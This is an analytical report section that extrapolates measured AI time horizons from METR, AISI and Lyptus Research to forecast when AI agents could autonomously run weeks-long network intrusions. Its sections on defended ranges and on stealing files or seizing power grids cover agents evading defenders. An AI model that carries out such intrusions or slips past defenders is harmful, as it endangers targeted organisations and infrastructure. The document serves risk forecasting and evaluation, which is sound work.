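METR has the longest record of task-length trends, mostly for software tasks. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three months since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November with new, harder tasks, and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

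AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, using at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks include finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length, called the horizon, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

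Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would have raised that to about 40 minutes by the following spring, but Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell how much further the model's horizon extended. It also couldn't tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

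The third series comes from Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, and covers offensive cybersecurity. It grew out of work by Sean Peters, one of the group's founders. Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found a 50% horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. The six-minute figure is probably an underestimate, partly because many of the human times came from the first team to solve a challenge in a competition, and such teams are unusually fast. Peters also noted that he had relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times and had tested each model only once per task.

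The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the Lyptus study used 291 tasks and found that time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Ten professional security experts helped to establish how long the tasks take people. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours. That is close to the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 on software tasks at about the same time, so hacking may not lag far behind programming.

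### Extending the trend to a working month and a working year

A working month is about 167 hours, 6.2 times METR's 27-hour horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach that length after 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months, in September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the 27-hour horizon and would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, until autumn 2028.

An intruder who needs access to a particular network would want better odds than 50%. Under Ord's constant-hazard formula, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to 8.7 hours at 80%. If the ratio between the two horizons is instead the one METR found for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only about 2.6 hours. METR finds that both horizons grow at similar rates, so the 80% horizon should reach any given length about six months after the 50% horizon under Ord's formula, or about a year after it under the Opus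 4.6 ratio.

The table gives the number of months from November 2026, at METR's doubling time and at the slower one Lyptus found for hacking:

| Success rate and starting horizon | Working month, doubling every 3.6 months | Working month, every 5.7 months | Working year, every 3.6 months | Working year, every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, from 27 hours | 9.5 | 15 | 22 | 35 |
| 80%, from 8.7 hours | 15 | 24 | 28 | 45 |
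| 80%, from 2.6 hours | 22 | 34 | 35 | 55 |

These assumptions alone move the date for a working month from September 2027 to September 2029, and the date for a working year from autumn 2028 to mid-2031.

At METR's rate, agents would have a 50% chance of completing the 240 hours of interdependent work in the medium team's campaign after about 11 months. Under the constant-hazard formula, an 80% chance would require a 50% horizon of about 750 hours, which METR's trend would reach in about April 2028. That horizon would be enough only if a campaign were as forgiving of mistakes as METR's tests.

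### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Estimates of the longest time horizons are based on the weakest data. In January, METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. None of the tasks took longer than 30 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added tasks that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AISI had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and had only a few human times for the six longest.

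METR's analysis suggests that 20% of estimates of how long a task takes humans are off by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates are especially likely to be too high, because an eight-hour task mistaken for a 25-hour one ends up among the longest. This makes the best models' time horizons look longer than they are.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler tested how much such errors matter. The analysis allowed for uncertainty in the human times, for tasks that no person had completed, and for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by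 a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizon estimate, which helps the extrapolation. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, every date projected at METR's rate comes only about four months later. That delay is the same however far ahead one projects, whereas the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length of the projection.

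METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people, which could bias the doubling time. The times recorded for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's figures suggest. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new suite in November has harder tasks, which makes its results even more difficult to compare with earlier ones. Comparing the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February, with the 27 hours in November would suggest a doubling time of about eight months. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, a leading model from February would have had a horizon of only about four hours on the November suite.

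Forecasts have the same problem. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after joining METR, she thought this was much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. November's 27 hours is very close to her original forecast, but the new tasks were harder than the ones she had in mind, so she may still have been right in March.

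### Whether an hour means the same thing on longer tasks

Even perfect measurements of how long tasks take humans wouldn't guarantee that the trend continues in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 older tasks from the results of 26 models. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

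Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, up to about a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why this trend should continue for longer tasks. If 200-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 50-hour ones, horizons will rise sharply. If they are much more difficult, progress will appear to stall even though models are improving as fast as before.

The curves predict different success rates for tasks of this length. For the 240 hours of interdependent work, the constant-hazard formula gave an agent with a 27-hour horizon a 0.2% chance of success, and the Weibull curve gave it about 8%. METR's logistic curve gives about 21%, if its slope is the same as for Opus 4.6. All three predict the same rate at 27 hours, so measuring success at that length can't show which is right.

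### Test conditions and real work

AISI's token limit makes its horizon estimates too short. It keeps the limit partly because agents succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon. In the Lyptus study, raising the token budget fivefold made GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon 3.4 times as long, which equals ten months of progress at that study's rate. An attacker who can afford more tokens may therefore have agents that can complete tasks well beyond the published cyber horizons.

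Most other features of the tests make agents look better than they would in ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

The November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard the group expects of its employees, although two of them lead its own index of AI capabilities.

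The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap makes the usual projections worthless. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI for research. His ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The METR-style horizons he estimates for the same models from Epoch AI's index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

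He also gives a larger ratio, 133, by comparing OpenAI's figure with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September. That estimate looks much too high, because METR's figure for November was 27 hours at 50%. But the smaller ratio fits METR's results quite well. If the real 80% horizon is between 2.6 and 8.7 hours, it is 13 to 44 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of the gap may exist because staff ask for things that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

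If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would trail the tests by only about 18 months, since the gap is about five doublings at METR's rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If so, adding a fixed delay to the projection would not correct it. But the data cover only four months at one company, and the work that staff give to AI may have become harder as the models improved.

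### The case for extending the trend to intrusions

Three groups using different tasks have found that time horizons double every six months or less, and two of them measured hacking directly. They disagree about how long the horizons are, but an error there shifts the projected dates by only a few months. Projections from the cyber data have also been too low. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time by almost half in three months, and the next two leading models exceeded even the new trend.

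Hacking should also suit the way developers train models. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers can reward a model for correct ones many thousands of times. Much of an intrusion can be checked in the same way, since a login, for example, either works or doesn't. GPT-6 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range suggests that separate hacking skills can combine into sustained work.

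Progress could also speed up as AI does more AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a doubling time of 3.6 months is too long.

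### The case against

A time horizon measures how an agent does on tasks that stay the same and don't punish failure, whereas a defended network can change and failed attempts can have consequences. None of the three series includes a defender who can expel the agent for setting off too many alerts. An agent could double its horizon in METR's tests by trying more approaches until one works, but doing this in an intrusion might get it caught sooner.

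A company that uses better AI to find its own flaws will also become harder to break into, whereas a 100-hour programming task from 2026 will still be a 100-hour task in 2028. If the work an intrusion requires doubled every year, an attacker whose horizon doubles every 3.6 months would still gain on the defenders, but only as fast as if its horizon doubled every 5.1 months against a fixed target. Defenders would have to improve much faster than that to stop the trend.

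The most important decisions in a long campaign, such as which server is worth weeks of effort, also get slow feedback. Models are weakest at these judgements, which are hard to train. A developer can score a short exercise thousands of times a day, but scoring one strategic decision in a month-long campaign requires playing out the rest of the campaign, and even then it may be unclear which decision was at fault.

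This objection is strongest for attacks on infrastructure, which depend on understanding how a particular plant behaves, and weaker for data theft, where most steps give quick feedback. The trend is therefore better for estimating how soon agents could steal files from a large company than how soon they could seize and hold a power grid.

### What each side should expect in 2027

Both sides could accept that METR's horizons will keep growing. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would be about 350 hours at the end of 2027, and at 5.7 months it would be about 140. The disagreement is mostly about what happens outside such tests:

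| Evidence in 2027 | If the trend extends to intrusions | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' internal data | Horizons for real work grow about as fast as those in tests | The gap keeps widening |
| Ranges with active defenders | The best agents soon succeed nearly as often as on undefended ranges | Agents that solve undefended ranges still get expelled |
| Tests in networks that change for weeks | Agents notice which of their notes are out of date | Results get worse with calendar time, even when there is little work to do |
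| Tasks that require judgement | Scores rise a few months behind those for coding | Scores hardly move while those for coding keep rising |
| Real intrusions | Operators set a goal and rarely correct the agent over several weeks | Long campaigns still depend on operators' corrections |

Ranges with active defenders would be the most informative, because they test the main objection directly and researchers can repeat them many times. Internal data from AI companies would be the next best, although it mostly concerns research and programming. If real-work horizons at several companies double about every four months during 2027, Naam's argument will be much weaker, even if those horizons are still short.

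The test horizons will become harder to check as they lengthen. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take a working month (167 hours) would require 16,700 hours of skilled work, more than eight working years. METR or AISI may therefore have to estimate almost all the human times for such tasks, which would make a reported horizon of 167 hours in September 2027 much less certain than the one-hour horizons of 2025.

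Reports of real intrusions will lag as well, because espionage often goes undetected for months. A campaign that an agent began in September 2027 might not be discovered until 2028. If nobody has reported an unaided campaign lasting several weeks by the end of 2027, that will be only weak evidence against the trend.
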